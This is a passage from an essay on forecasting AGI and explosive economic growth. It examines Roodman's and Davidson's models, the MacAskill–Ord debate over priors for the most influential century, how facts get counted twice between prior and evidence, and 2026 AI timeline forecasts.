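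The model fits well overall but has two long runs of misses. When Roodman fitted it only to data up to 1700, actual output in 1820 was at the 95th percentile of the simulated paths. Output in 1870 and 1913 was also above the 90th percentile of projections from earlier data. Since 1960, growth has repeatedly fallen short of the model's projections. The formula above, which reaches infinite output in 2047, implies growth of about 6.5% in 2019, while the actual average since 2000 was under 4%. Errors that persist in one direction for decades suggest that the model leaves out something important.

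Extrapolations of this kind have failed before. In 1960 the cyberneticist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a similar curve to world population and predicted, tongue in cheek, that it would become infinite on Friday, November 13, 2026. Population growth peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968 and had halved by 2020.

The starting date strongly affects what Roodman's model implies about the past. The model makes an eventual explosion nearly certain from the outset when fitted from 10,000 BC, but gives early humans a 97.8% chance of never taking off when fitted from a million years BC. Roodman suggests that the model may be badly incomplete, or that humanity may have been very lucky, in which case only the lucky histories contain anyone to study economic growth. The second explanation applies Carter's observation selection effect to economic history instead of evolution.

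Fits to shorter periods give very different dates for infinite growth. In AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends*, fits to data from about 0 to 500 AD predict infinite growth between 1700 and 2000. Fits to data from 500 to 1000 predict it around 2100, and fits to data from 1300 to 1950 predict it in the late twentieth century.

### The case for the last 150 years

In the richest countries, income per person has grown by about 2% a year for 150 years. This record is the main alternative to the 10,000-year one. In *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, Davidson (2021) weighs the two in asking whether explosive growth, which he defines as the world economy growing by more than 30% in a year, will happen before 2100.

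One argument for the shorter period is that its data are far better. Garfinkel (2020), in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, found most of the older figures extremely unreliable. Widely used population estimates for 10,000 BC to 400 BC seem to come from one speculative paragraph in an earlier book. Growth clearly sped up around the industrial revolution, but Garfinkel found almost no evidence that this continued an older trend, so it could have been a one-off change.

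Roodman checked whether errors in the old data mattered. Raising or lowering all the ancient figures together, by wide margins, only moved the projected date of infinite output to 2043 or 2050. But this doesn't address Garfinkel's main worry about the pattern of growth between the ancient dates.

Paul Christiano accepted much of the criticism of the data but still favored continuous acceleration. He agreed that an error of a factor of 1.5 in the population estimate for the year 1 could erase the apparent speed-up after it, and that real errors could easily be larger. In his view, discarding that data removes one piece of support for continuous acceleration and leaves forecasters closer to their priors. His own prior favors continuous acceleration because a series of separate eras needs more adjustable numbers to fit the same history. He also thinks the separate eras fit the better data since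 1500 badly. Another commenter found the argument from simplicity only mildly persuasive, because specific stories about what caused each revolution make sudden changes more believable.

Supporters of the long view also argue that 150 years is too short to rule out another change in growth. World growth reached 0.3% a year around 1400 and 3% shortly after 1900, and each rate was far above anything seen before. Someone who had dismissed unprecedented growth rates would have been wrong both times. Karnofsky suggests the recent lack of acceleration could be a "blip".

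Davidson thinks he can explain both periods. For most of history, more ideas led to more output, more output fed more people, and more people had more ideas. If you double the workers and the factories, you can double output using the same ideas, because any number of factories can use an idea at once. If the ideas improve as well, output more than doubles, which economists call increasing returns.

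From about 1880, families in rich countries had fewer children as they became richer, so extra output no longer produced extra people and the loop stopped. On this account, that change, rather than chance, caused the steady period, and Roodman's model should fail after 1880 because it assumes that output produces people. But if AI could do nearly all human work, extra output could buy extra AI workers, and the loop would start again.

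This is a better reason to take explosive growth seriously than the curve alone, but it makes the forecast depend on AI. Davidson puts the chance of explosive growth this century above 10%. He combines a chance of more than 30% that sufficiently advanced AI arrives in time with a chance of more than one in three that it then causes explosive growth. The 30% figure comes from AI forecasts, including Cotra's and his own, so the 10% isn't new evidence that AGI is coming. The growth record mainly weakens an objection to those forecasts.

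Most economists haven't accepted the long view. In a survey that Davidson cites, every expert thought it at least 90% likely that income per person would grow by less than 5% a year on average until 2100. But the survey didn't mention advanced AI, and it showed them growth figures only for the twentieth century, which may have shaped their answers.

Even the steady trend may imply slowing percentage growth. Jones, López-Salido and Philippon (2026), in *Is Growth Additive?*, find that productivity rises by roughly constant amounts instead of constant percentages. If productivity starts at 100 and gains 2 points a year, it grows by 2% at first but by only 1% after fifty years. Davidson also thinks a slowdown is the most likely outcome without major progress in AI, because slower population growth will mean fewer new researchers.

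### How much two or three transitions can show

World history includes only one change from hunting to farming and one from farming to industry. Hanson gets a third case by including the change from brain growth to human population growth, but doing so compares two quite different quantities.

If he is right that each speed-up is a random draw from the same distribution, then with three past values, a fourth is equally likely to be the smallest, the second smallest, the second largest or the largest. It has only a 50% chance of falling within the range of the first three. Without the brains, there are only two past values, and the chance is one in three. So on the economic cases alone, the estimate of 1.3 to 2.3 weeks is probably wrong, even if a new era arrives and the rest of the model is correct.

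The cases aren't independent either, since industry grew out of farming societies and depended on the food and people they produced. And the class contains only transitions that happened, so it can't show how often growth settles at a final rate. Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth*, also by Karnofsky, concedes that there aren't strong reasons to expect growth eras to follow a pattern, though he still considers Hanson's extrapolation a reasonable best guess.

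The number of transitions also depends on what you measure. *Additive Growth* (Philippon 2023) finds that annual gains in productivity became larger around 1650, 1830 and 1930. That is about one change every 125 years, compared with one every 5,000 years in Davidson's class of inventions that transformed society. However, the higher rate isn't a base rate for transformative AI, because the change around 1930 did not amount to another industrial revolution.

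Comparing separate regions can add some cases. The economist Michael Kremer looked at five regions that had been isolated from one another and found that their ranking by technology in 1500 exactly matched their ranking by population in 10,000 BC. If the two rankings were unrelated, the chance of a perfect match would be 1 in 120. This supports the loop from people to ideas, although Davidson notes that other differences could explain part of it, such as Eurasia's better supply of plants and animals to domesticate. The match is evidence about how growth worked before 1500 and doesn't settle whether the loop will restart.

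Roodman, replying in the comments on Garfinkel's essay, accepted that growth may have come in episodes and gave significant weight to the possibility that they are all in the past. But he argued that another was still possible. A forecaster who gives even a small weight to the long record should give more weight to extreme outcomes than one who relies only on recent growth. That seems right, but it is a much weaker conclusion than a forecast of 2047.

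### Would AI break the steady trend?

Recent economic research focuses less on the shape of the growth curve and more on what AI would have to change to speed up growth. In *AI and Our Economic Future* (2026), the economist Charles Jones considers it "distinctly possible" that automating intelligence will raise growth above the roughly 2% a year of the past 150 years. He expects "weak links", tasks that machines still can't do well, to delay the speedup. For example, a person with a desktop computer has 100 million times as many transistors as people could use in the 1970s but isn't 100 million times as productive, because someone still has to decide what to compute.

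Suppose a job consists of ten tasks that each take an hour, and machines can now do nine of them instantly. Output per worker rises tenfold, but it can't rise further until someone automates the last task, the weak link, however much the machines improve at the other nine. Jones concludes that growth will accelerate only after automation removes the vast majority of weak links.

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, look for guidance in the history of automation instead of total growth. They find that machine productivity on a given task has risen at least 3 percentage points a year faster than human productivity. Automation helps mainly by moving tasks from slowly improving humans to quickly improving machines. Markus' Academy's summary of their work, *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), attributes around half of past growth to automation.

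Jones and Tonetti's forecasts depend heavily on how fast automation proceeds. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) reports one result in which AI makes output only 4% higher by 2040, with an explosion perhaps detectable some time after 2100. In their fastest scenario, where all machines improve as quickly as computer chips have, growth reaches 13% a year by 2040. Bayesian Investor, in *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026), expects at least 30% by then, mainly because he thinks automation will happen earlier than Jones and Tonetti allow.

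Many other estimates are far lower. Most of those collected in *AI worsens climate change, integrated assessment shows* (2026) have AI adding between 0.25 and 2 percentage points to annual growth. The paper describes such estimates as conservative because they rely on historical data in which AI is largely grouped with the wider information technology sector. Here too, the estimate depends heavily on the reference class. The past few decades of computing are a good guide if AI is another kind of software, but not if it is a new supply of workers and researchers.

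MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, take the second view. Human research effort grows by less than 5% a year, while they estimate that the total cognitive work done by AI is growing more than 500 times as fast. Once AI does about as much of this work as people do, they expect the total to grow so quickly that a century of technological progress could fit into a decade. They acknowledge that fields that need slow or expensive experiments, such as drug development, would speed up less. Economists who emphasize weak links expect bottlenecks of this kind throughout the economy.

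Growth statistics may not settle the dispute in time to help a forecaster. The economic data of 2021 showed no sign of explosive growth, which Davidson took as a reason to doubt that it would begin within about twenty years. But Yudkowsky, as quoted in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026), expects growth to stay around 5% a year until a sudden catastrophe caused by AI. If he is right, steady growth could continue until AGI arrives.

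## How can moving facts between prior and evidence distort a forecast?

Many of these distortions come from confusing two meanings of "background". A fact can be background because the forecaster used it to set the prior, or because everyone already knows it. A fact that everyone knows may still have had no effect on the prior.

A skeptic might reason that people have existed for about 2,000 centuries without building AGI, so the chance of AGI this century is about 1 in 2,000. If someone objects that this century has laboratories and computers, the skeptic answers that these are background knowledge. But the calculation gives this century the same chance as any Stone Age century, so it leaves them out. An enthusiast who accepts all the same facts can make the opposite mistake and count some of them twice, starting at 30% because human brains and modern industry exist, then going up to 60%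 because brains show that intelligence is possible and industry shows how fast technology can change the world.

You can usually tell whether a prior already includes a fact by asking whether the prior would have been different if the fact were false. The skeptic would still have said 1 in 2,000 if the industrial revolution had never happened, so it should still be counted as evidence. The enthusiast would have started lower than 30%, so that prior already includes it.

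### MacAskill's argument from a low prior

In real debates it is harder to tell whether a fact is already in the prior, because people seldom say what went into it. One well-documented debate is about whether we live at the most influential time in history. In *Are we living at the most influential time in history?*, the philosopher MacAskill (2019) measures a time's influence by how much good someone who cares about the far future could do by spending extra resources then rather than investing them for later.

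MacAskill guesses that civilization has a 0.01% chance of lasting a trillion years, which gives an expected future of at least a million centuries. Only one century can be the most influential, so the prior for ours is 1 in a million. Counting only the first tenth of that time raises the prior to 1 in 100,000.

Raising a prior of 1 in 100,000 to 10% takes a Bayes factor of more than 10,000. By comparison, a medical trial that just reaches the usual threshold of statistical significance has a Bayes factor of about 3. MacAskill also considers how often people would see signs that they live at the decisive time when they don't. If this happened in even one of the past hundred centuries, the signs we see today have a Bayes factor of at most 100, which raises the prior to only 1 in 1,000.

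In *Are we living at the hinge of history?*, MacAskill (2020) applies the argument to people instead of centuries, using the self-sampling assumption. If a trillion trillion people will ever live, your prior probability of being among the million most influential is 1 in 10¹⁸. Bostrom and Yudkowsky think the first superintelligent machine could determine the rest of history, and that it may arrive fairly soon. If so, people alive today are among the most influential ever. MacAskill argues that anyone who can't believe this about people today must also reject Bostrom and Yudkowsky's view of AI.

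### Ord's reply

Toby Ord, another philosopher, replied in the comments on MacAskill's post that the conclusion depended mostly on the prior and that a uniform prior was the wrong choice. Extinction and the permanent fixing of civilization's values can each happen only once. If either happens early, it can't happen later, so the prior should decline over time.

Ord uses Laplace's rule and a close variant. Our species has existed for about 2,000 centuries, apparently without such an event, so Laplace's rule gives a chance of about 1 in 2,000 for the next century. The variant, which Ord prefers, gives 1 in 4,000. But few people lived in most of those centuries. About a twentieth of everyone who has ever lived is alive now, so counting lives instead of years gives 5%, or 2.5% under the variant. Ord thinks the available evidence could easily raise the estimate above 10%.

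MacAskill replied that he had treated our early place in history as an argument for moving away from the prior, but could understand putting it in the prior instead. The 2020 paper says more firmly that such considerations "shouldn't be built into one's fundamental prior".

Either choice works if our early position gets counted once. Ord puts the number of people who have lived so far at about 100 billion. Here is what happens when we add that fact to MacAskill's prior:

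| | A hundred trillion people ever live | A trillion trillion people ever live |
|---|---|---|
| Prior chance of being among the million most influential | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 10¹⁸ |
| Share of all people who are among the first 100 billion | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10¹³ |
| Chance once you know you are among them, if all of the top million are too | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| The same, if there is only a 10% chance that the top million are that early | 1 in a million | 1 in a million |

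If influential people tend to live early, the size of the future cancels out of the forecast. A larger future lowers the prior that we are influential, but it also makes our early position rarer and so stronger evidence of influence. The tiny prior therefore matters only to someone who forgets to count our early position as evidence, or who doubts that early people have special influence.

MacAskill does have such doubts. A well-educated European in 1600 believed that witches could summon storms and had little idea how to help the distant future. MacAskill thinks that person should have passed resources on to us, and expects later generations to know far more than we do. This disagreement is about evidence, and a figure like 1 in 10¹⁸ makes it easy to overlook. Mogensen (2022), in *The Hinge of History Hypothesis*, criticizes MacAskill's arguments from the low prior and from growing knowledge,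 and finds his definition of influence ambiguous.

Some considerations are hard to trace in the 2020 paper. MacAskill writes that living on a single planet should cause a "major update" and considers fast growth the strongest argument that our time is special, but he doesn't attach a Bayes factor to either or give a final probability. His 2019 post gave a final probability of between 0.1% and 1%. The blog post *Some initial thoughts on “Are We Living At The Hinge Of History”?* calls the lack of numbers unfortunate. It also objects to leaving a consideration out of the discussion because an economic model already accounts for it. The paper leaves out the yearly risk of extinction, which makes early centuries more likely to have people in them, because the model includes that risk in its discount rate. A reader who takes only the low probability from the paper will therefore miss the effect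 of that risk.

Ord's 5% already reflects how few people have lived so far, so a forecaster who starts from it and then raises it because we live early counts the same fact twice.

One commenter thought that Ord had also assumed that we live extremely early. Ord denied this, because his kind of prior gives us only a one in a million chance of being in the first millionth of all people. The commenter answered that the 5% must then come mostly from short futures, and that the chance of having great influence over a *vast* future was still tiny. This seems right, but it shows that MacAskill and Ord were estimating different things. MacAskill estimated the chance of being unusually influential among an enormous population, and Ord estimated the chance that a decisive event happens this century. Forecasting AI requires an estimate of Ord's kind, because the question is whether an event happens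 by a certain date.

### The burden of proof

Many people respond to forecasts of transformative AI this century by saying that such a wild claim needs very good arguments. Karnofsky suggests that this reaction usually comes from some simple way of looking at the claim that makes it seem unlikely. For example, almost no startups become the next Google, so a founder who expects their startup to do so has to explain what makes it different.

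Karnofsky gives a 15–30% chance that this is the most important century. If humans have existed for 50,000 to 5 million years and will last as long again, the prior for any one century is between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100,000. If civilization will last for billions of years, the prior is below 1 in 10 million. He then adds facts that aren't specific to AI. People went from the first civilizations to computers and space exploration in about 10,000 years, so it seems reasonable to give a 10% chance that they will start a lasting, galaxy-wide civilization in the next 10,000. Spread over 100 centuries, that is about 1 in 1,000 per century.

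In his paper, MacAskill argues that if there is even a 10% chance that the most influential time falls in a period of unusually fast growth, there is at least a 10% chance that we live in the most influential 10,000 years. Dividing this evenly among 100 centuries gives the same figure of 1 in 1,000. MacAskill treats growth as evidence against a low prior, while Karnofsky uses similar facts to correct the prior, but the result is the same.

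Going from 1 in 1,000 to Karnofsky's 15–30% requires a further Bayes factor of about 180 to 430. Karnofsky accepts that further facts about this century and about AI have to meet this remaining burden of proof. MacAskill doubts that informal arguments can be that strong. Their disagreement is much narrower than the one between 1 in 10¹⁸ and 5%.

Karnofsky also uses Davidson's forecast and the history of economic growth as starting points. These overlap, because the industrial revolution is part of what makes recent centuries look special, one of the two successes in Davidson's class of transformative inventions, and a large part of the acceleration in the growth record. Karnofsky legitimately uses each to answer a different objection, but multiplying them together as if they were independent would count the industrial revolution three times.

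Skeptics can make this mistake too. A common objection is that people have overhyped AI many times before. Karnofsky answers that expectations of human-level AI were too high mainly between 1956 and 1973. But even if the hype had been constant, a skeptic couldn't simply lower a forecast like Davidson's to correct for it. The early predictions failed because AGI didn't arrive, and Davidson has already counted that. Their failure is additional evidence only about how far to trust the people who make such predictions.

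### Estimates that already include a fact

Forecasters can also count a fact twice without realizing it. If hindsight influenced Davidson's preferred range of first-trial probabilities, as he admitted it might have, past failures lowered his forecast twice, first when he chose the range and again when he counted them as trials. The resulting error is at most the effect of the second count. In the yearly model, that count lowered the forecast for 2036 from 5.1% to 4.2% with a first-trial probability of 1/300, and from 14% to 8.9% with 1/100.

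The same problem arises when people borrow estimates from each other. In 2023, Nuño Sempere wrote that one reason he distrusted very high estimates of the risk of human extinction from AI was that a small, intelligent community had spent years producing arguments that AI is dangerous, while no community had put as much effort into looking for counterarguments. The arguments people hear may therefore be lopsided even if each one seems good.

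A commenter whose own estimate was about 5% replied that it already accounted for such worries. The commenter had found the arguments for danger fairly persuasive, arrived at a higher number, and then lowered it for reasons like Sempere's. Anyone who read Sempere's essay and then lowered that 5% would be making the same correction twice. Avoiding this requires knowing how the other person reached the number.

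### Which class AI belongs to

The choice of reference class can also determine which facts get counted. When Hanson and Yudkowsky debated AI on their shared blog in 2008, Hanson compared it with farming and industry, which had each sped up economic growth. Yudkowsky objected that machines able to improve their own design would be unlike either, and he relied more on how human intelligence evolved. The industrial revolution supplies a base rate in Hanson's reference class, but on Yudkowsky's view it is of little use for forecasting AI.

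The disagreement came up again in the comments on Sempere's essay. Sempere argued that AI as transformative as the industrial revolution might not be that alarming, since people adapted to industry. A commenter from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded, saw no reason to expect AI and the industrial revolution to be similar, because the ability to reason and do science is very different from what a steam engine can do.

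This commenter also used human intelligence in two ways. He listed the idea that intelligence is a property of matter, not souls, among the background assumptions he hadn't bothered to state. Elsewhere, he used human minds as evidence that general intelligence is powerful, since human brains evolved without any selection for astrophysics, yet they can do it and many other sciences. This isn't double counting, because the existence of minds shows that matter can think, while their success at science is a further fact that bears on how much a general thinker can do.

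Another commenter thought that priors, or broader worldviews, explained much of the dispute over AI risk. Someone else replied that people who share so much information should mostly have converged by now, and that blaming priors lets them avoid finding out why they disagree. Convergence isn't guaranteed, because two people can give the same fact different Bayes factors. But people do often stop asking for reasons once someone calls a claim a prior.

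Calling something an "outside view" can have the same effect. In Center on Long-Term Risk's *Taboo "Outside View"*, Kokotajlo recommends dropping the term because it is easy to abuse and its meaning has expanded too much. He lists the many things people call outside views, beginning with reference class forecasting. One commenter contrasted good forecasters, who might extend a steady twenty-year trend by five years, with people who pick five historical events that ended the same way and claim AI will be the sixth. Kokotajlo agreed and said he would add analogy to the list.

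MacAskill's 2019 post shows how broad the term "outside view" has become. It describes the uniform prior as an outside-view argument against our time being the most influential, and our early position and fast growth as outside-view arguments for it. A reader can't tell from the term which facts are in the prior and which are evidence.

Some forecasters still defend the outside view because they think people reason so badly from the details of a case that even a poor reference class does better. Kahneman's textbook project supports this when there are many similar projects to count, but it is much weaker support when the class contains two or three revolutions.

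### Leaving facts out on purpose

A forecaster can legitimately leave well-known facts out of a prior, as long as they list those facts and add them later. Davidson does this by setting aside what AI systems have achieved. The resulting prior can serve as a partly independent check on forecasts like Cotra's, which depend on technical details. It also lets people who disagree about those details agree on a starting point.

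You can work out how much the omitted facts would have to contribute. Davidson's central forecast gives AGI an 8% chance by 2036, 13% by 2060 and 20% by 2100. In 2021, Karnofsky gave transformative AI more than 10%, about 50% and about two-thirds for the same dates. If you treat the two targets as the same, the omitted facts need a combined Bayes factor of at least 1.3 for 2036, about 7 for 2060 and 8 for 2100 to explain the difference. You can then ask whether the evidence about AI is that strong.

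The 8% misleads readers when someone quotes it as a complete forecast. They never add the facts Davidson left out, so they make the skeptic's mistake even though he listed those facts.

### Checks on a forecast

A forecaster can catch most of these errors by writing a single list of facts and marking where each one enters the calculation. Here is such a list for the debate between MacAskill and Ord:

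| Fact | MacAskill's 2020 paper | Ord's reply |
|---|---|---|
| An enormous number of people may live in the future | Prior | Not used |
| About 100 billion people have lived so far | Evidence | Prior |
| An early catastrophe would rule out later ones | Discount rate | Prior |
| The economy is growing unusually fast | Evidence | Still to be added |
| Everyone lives on one planet | Evidence | Still to be added |

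The commenter who discussed souls and matter warned that people can always add more background assumptions. That is true, but the list only needs facts that would noticeably change the forecast if they were false.

Stating a date of ignorance, after which the imagined forecaster receives no more news, also helps. Davidson's forecaster goes into isolation in 1956, so they know about industry and the first computers but not about later AI systems. The skeptic who counts 2,000 centuries has in effect set the date at the origin of our species, and so must still count farming, industry and computers as evidence. This check doesn't work for human existence, because no forecaster could have lived before people existed.

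Forecasters should apply the same rule to welcome and unwelcome facts. A skeptic who counts each year without AGI since 1956 as evidence should also count the progress made in those years. An enthusiast who ignores failures before 2000 because computers were too slow can't also count the early programs' successes as a sign that AGI is easy, unless they explain why slow computers make only the failures uninformative.

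Another check is to move a fact from the prior to the evidence and recalculate, which should give the same answer. Ord suggested that people unsure which prior to use could mix his with MacAskill's, and that his would still give a substantial probability. Suppose you give equal weight to Laplace's rule and to a uniform prior over a million centuries, and treat both as predictions of the same event. If you combine their forecasts today, after 2,000 centuries without the event, it has about a 1 in 4,000 chance of happening in the next century.

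Suppose instead that you combine the two priors at the beginning and treat the 2,000 centuries as evidence. Laplace's rule gave a 1 in 2,001 chance of waiting this long, compared with 99.8% for the uniform prior. The weight on Laplace's rule therefore falls from 50% to about 0.05%, and the chance for the next century falls to about 1 in 800,000. The answers differ by a factor of 200 because the first calculation used the long wait to update each forecast but not the weights. When a commenter raised this problem under MacAskill's post, Ord agreed that combining at the beginning might be better, and that it would reduce or remove the effect he had described.

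A forecaster can also test a method by applying it to other questions. MacAskill pointed out that under Laplace's rule, the first person ever to live should have thought they had a 50% chance of being the strongest person ever, even if they expected billions more people to follow. Ord replied that he would use the rule only when the future population is very uncertain, or when an early event rules out later ones. MacAskill's prior has trouble with other cases. A commenter noted that a uniform prior would have made it very unlikely that people would reach the Moon within humanity's first million years. Another replied that priors like Ord's would have made it very unlikely that such things would take so long.

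The natural way to test a method for forecasting AGI is to apply it to other ambitious technologies. A reader of Davidson's forecast suggested medicine that extends life faster than people age, mind reading, fully immersive virtual reality and accurate forecasts more than ten years ahead, and Davidson agreed that the framework could apply to them. Suppose researchers have pursued twenty such goals, each for as long as they have pursued AGI. If each has a 4% chance of arriving by 2036, as in the yearly model, we should expect about 0.8 of them by then. A forecaster who thinks that is far too many or too few should change the method for all twenty, including AGI.

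## How much does the prior still matter now that AI can be observed?

Davidson left the achievements of AI systems out of his forecast so that readers could add them later. There is far more to add in December 2026 than there was in 2021. A forecaster can calculate how large the Bayes factor of this evidence must be to outweigh the prior.

### How strong the evidence has to be

Raising a probability *p* to 50% takes a Bayes factor of (1 − *p*)/*p*. Davidson's low estimate for AGI by 2036 was 1%, his yearly model gave about 4%, and his central estimate was 8%. Raising these to 50% takes factors of 99, 24 and 11.5. The firmest skeptics of 2025 put the chance of AGI within seven years below 0.1%, which would take a factor of at least about 1,000.

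| Prior | Factor needed to reach 50% | After a factor of 10 | After a factor of 100 | After a factor of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 999 | 1% | 9% | 50% |
| 1% | 99 | 9% | 50% | 91% |
| 4% | 24 | 29% | 81% | 98% |
| 8% | 11.5 | 47% | 90% | 99% |

Moderately strong evidence can make a disagreement look worse. Two people who start at 1% and 8% are 7 percentage points apart. After evidence that multiplies the odds by 100, they are about 40 points apart, although both have updated correctly. Only much stronger evidence brings their estimates close together again.

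The factor is the probability of seeing AI as capable as today's if AGI arrives by 2036, divided by the probability of seeing it if AGI doesn't. If those probabilities are 50% and 5%, the factor is 10. If the first stays at 50%, a factor of 99 requires the second to be about 0.5%, which means that AI would almost never have got this far if AGI were still more than ten years away. We have no record of earlier cases to check that against, so weighing the evidence raises the reference class problem again.

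Multiplying separate factors for coding, mathematics and research would give too large a result. The same few models produced most of the evidence in all three areas, so once you know about one, the others are less surprising. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, find that the abilities most relevant to AI research and development (R&D) are also getting harder to measure.

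### Rerunning the yearly model

AGI still hasn't arrived by Davidson's definition. For example, Epoch AI gave six models 11 realistic tasks from its own work, such as designing graphics and drafting short articles, and concluded that they could "not yet" automate that work (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*).

If we count 2026 as a failure, there have been 70 since 1956, and ten years remain until the end of 2036. With a first-trial probability of 1/300, the yearly model now gives

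$$\frac{10}{300 + 70 + 9} \approx 2.6\%$$

| First-trial probability | AGI by 2036, seen from the end of 2020 | AGI by 2036, seen from the end of 2026 | AGI within 16 years of the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (Laplace) | 20% | 12% | 18% |
| 1/100 | 8.9% | 5.6% | 8.6% |
| 1/300 | 4.2% | 2.6% | 4.2% |
| 1/1000 | 1.5% | 0.9% | 1.5% |

Nearly all of the fall comes from the shorter window. Six more failures barely change the yearly chance, because a forecaster who starts from 1/300 already expected them. The forecast for the next 16 years is still 4.2%.

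The only fact about AI that the yearly model uses is that AGI hasn't arrived. It leaves out AI's enormous improvement over those six years, and would give the same 2.6% if progress had stopped in 2020. The fall is therefore not evidence against recent progress, and anyone who wants to count that progress has to add it separately. Getting from 2.6% to 50% would take evidence that multiplies the odds by about 37.

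Davidson's version based on computation does respond to how quickly developers have scaled up. His forecasts of prices and spending imply that the computation used in the largest training run would grow 1.6-fold a year with low spending and 2.5-fold with high spending. If it has grown at the rate mentioned earlier, 3.6-fold a year since GPT-3, it has already reached the low-spending forecast for 2036. At Davidson's prices, a run of that size would cost about $1.8 billion today, more than the $1 billion in his central forecast for 2036.

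These figures are extrapolated from a trend, not taken from company accounts. New AI computing capacity provides a rough check on them. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that the capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. That matches Davidson's high-spending growth rate, although it covers the whole industry rather than the largest single training run.

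Faster growth doesn't fix the model's forecast, however. With 3.6-fold growth, the rule that converts research into computation gives about 227 failed trials by 2026. If computation then grows between 2.5-fold and 3.6-fold a year, the chance of AGI by 2036 is between 8% and 10%. That is higher than the yearly model's result, but each increase in computation that didn't produce AGI still counts as a failure, however much it improved the systems. If we count research instead, and it still grows at 11% a year, the chance is 5%, down from 8% in 2020.

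### What current forecasts are forecasting

Forecasts that use current capabilities are mostly much higher, but they concern different milestones. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), published in November, is the latest forecast from the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports answers given in April and May by a panel of AI experts and superforecasters (people with a strong forecasting record). In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel (2026) brought together Kokotajlo, a coauthor of the November forecast, and Erdil, now a researcher at Google DeepMind.

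| Forecast | Milestone | Probability or date |
|---|---|---|
| Davidson's yearly model, rerun | Programs can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost | 2.6% by 2036 |
| Lifland and colleagues | A company would rather have only AI researchers than the world's best human researchers without AI | Likely in 2027 |
| Lifland and colleagues | AI is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% before 2028 |
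| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | AI outperforms 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of their useful non-physical tasks, for at most five times the cost | 80% before 2100, with a median of 2050 if it happens |
| Erdil, in Patel | An intelligence explosion produces AI more competent than any human expert | About 20% before 2029 |
| Erdil, in Patel | Full automation | Median of 2040 |

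The November forecast assumes that nobody deliberately slows AI down much. Its main evidence is METR's study of how much AI speeds up research at Anthropic. METR, which evaluates AI systems, estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, with a range from 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI caused perhaps 80% of the increase. Lifland and colleagues convert this into a speedup of 1.7 times due to AI. The low end of METR's range would give a speedup of only about 1.2 times.

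They then extrapolate in several ways. Extending the recent rate of progress in a straight line predicts automated researchers by the second half of 2027, and other simple methods give dates up to mid-2028. These methods share some of their evidence, so their agreement is weaker support than it looks.

The group also kept only the runs of its own AI progress simulation in which AI was speeding up research 1.7-fold by November 2026. The median date among those runs was February 2027. This is ordinary Bayesian updating, but it depends on a small and unusual share of the runs, since even the most aggressive version of the simulation had given a speedup that large a probability of less than 4%. The dates moved later when the group also required a speedup of only 1.2-fold in May. A result this surprising can also mean that the model is wrong, and the group lists possible reasons without reaching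 a firm conclusion.

The panel's date of 2050 applies only if AGI arrives before 2100, which the median expert thought 80% likely. Combining the two answers gives roughly a 20% chance by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, so the chance reaches 50% in the late 2050s. These forecasts are also for when most of the panel would *agree* that AGI exists, which might be later than when AGI arrives.

The panel answered months before METR's study of Anthropic, and AI was already progressing faster than some of the panel's shorter-term forecasts. One question asked for the longest software tasks that AI would be able to complete 80% of the time by the end of 2026. Task length was measured by how long human experts take. The median expert said 3.4 hours and the median superforecaster said 3.5 hours. On May 8, three days before the survey closed, METR estimated 3 hours and 6 minutes for an early version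 of Anthropic's Mythos model.

### Priors, evidence or definitions

Some of the gap between 2027 and 2050 comes from differing definitions. AI could take over AI research years before it outperforms most professionals in every office job, so both dates could be right. But Sarma and colleagues find substantial disagreement even among people with the same definitions and information, including people in the same organization.

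Kokotajlo and Erdil, for example, disagree about a "software-only singularity", in which AI keeps improving AI research without needing much more hardware or new data, and the feedback continues for many orders of magnitude. Erdil gives this a 10–20% chance over the next three years and thinks the evidence doesn't justify more. Kokotajlo gives it more than 50%. Moving from Erdil's range to 50% takes a Bayes factor of 4 to 9, about the same as the difference between Davidson's low and central estimates.

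Two forecasters can agree that AI is speeding up research now and still disagree about how long the feedback would last, because nobody has observed what happens after AI takes over all the research. Each has to rely on a prior about feedback of this kind.

Forecasters with different priors may also read the available tests differently. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, tested whether leading models could invent a training technique as good as one from a recent human paper that the models hadn't seen. In the human technique, an AI system teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Despite using thousands of dollars' worth of computing time, the best attempt achieved 15% of the human technique's gain.

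This is compatible with METR's finding, since AI can speed up research by writing code and running experiments without having the best ideas. A skeptic may think invention is the hard part and could take decades, while someone who expects rapid progress may see 15% as an early point on a steep curve. One technique is too small a sample to decide between these views, but similar tests over the next year could help.

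The same thing happened with METR's measurements of task length. In August 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) described a "huge" weakness in using them to forecast when AI will automate coding. Nobody knows what task length would be enough to automate coding, or whether any finite length would be. People also disagree about whether the trend will curve upward, and the answer can change the forecast enormously.

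The strongest skeptics of 2025 read the evidence differently. They thought that benchmarks mostly reward memorization, that AI needs far more examples than a person to learn something new, and that AGI would therefore require a new approach. They doubted that such an approach, even if found soon, could lead to AGI by 2032. One reply is that language models went from an obscure research idea in 2018 to widespread use in about seven years. Another is that AI can be worse than people at learning and still take over much of their work, because it is fast and cheap.

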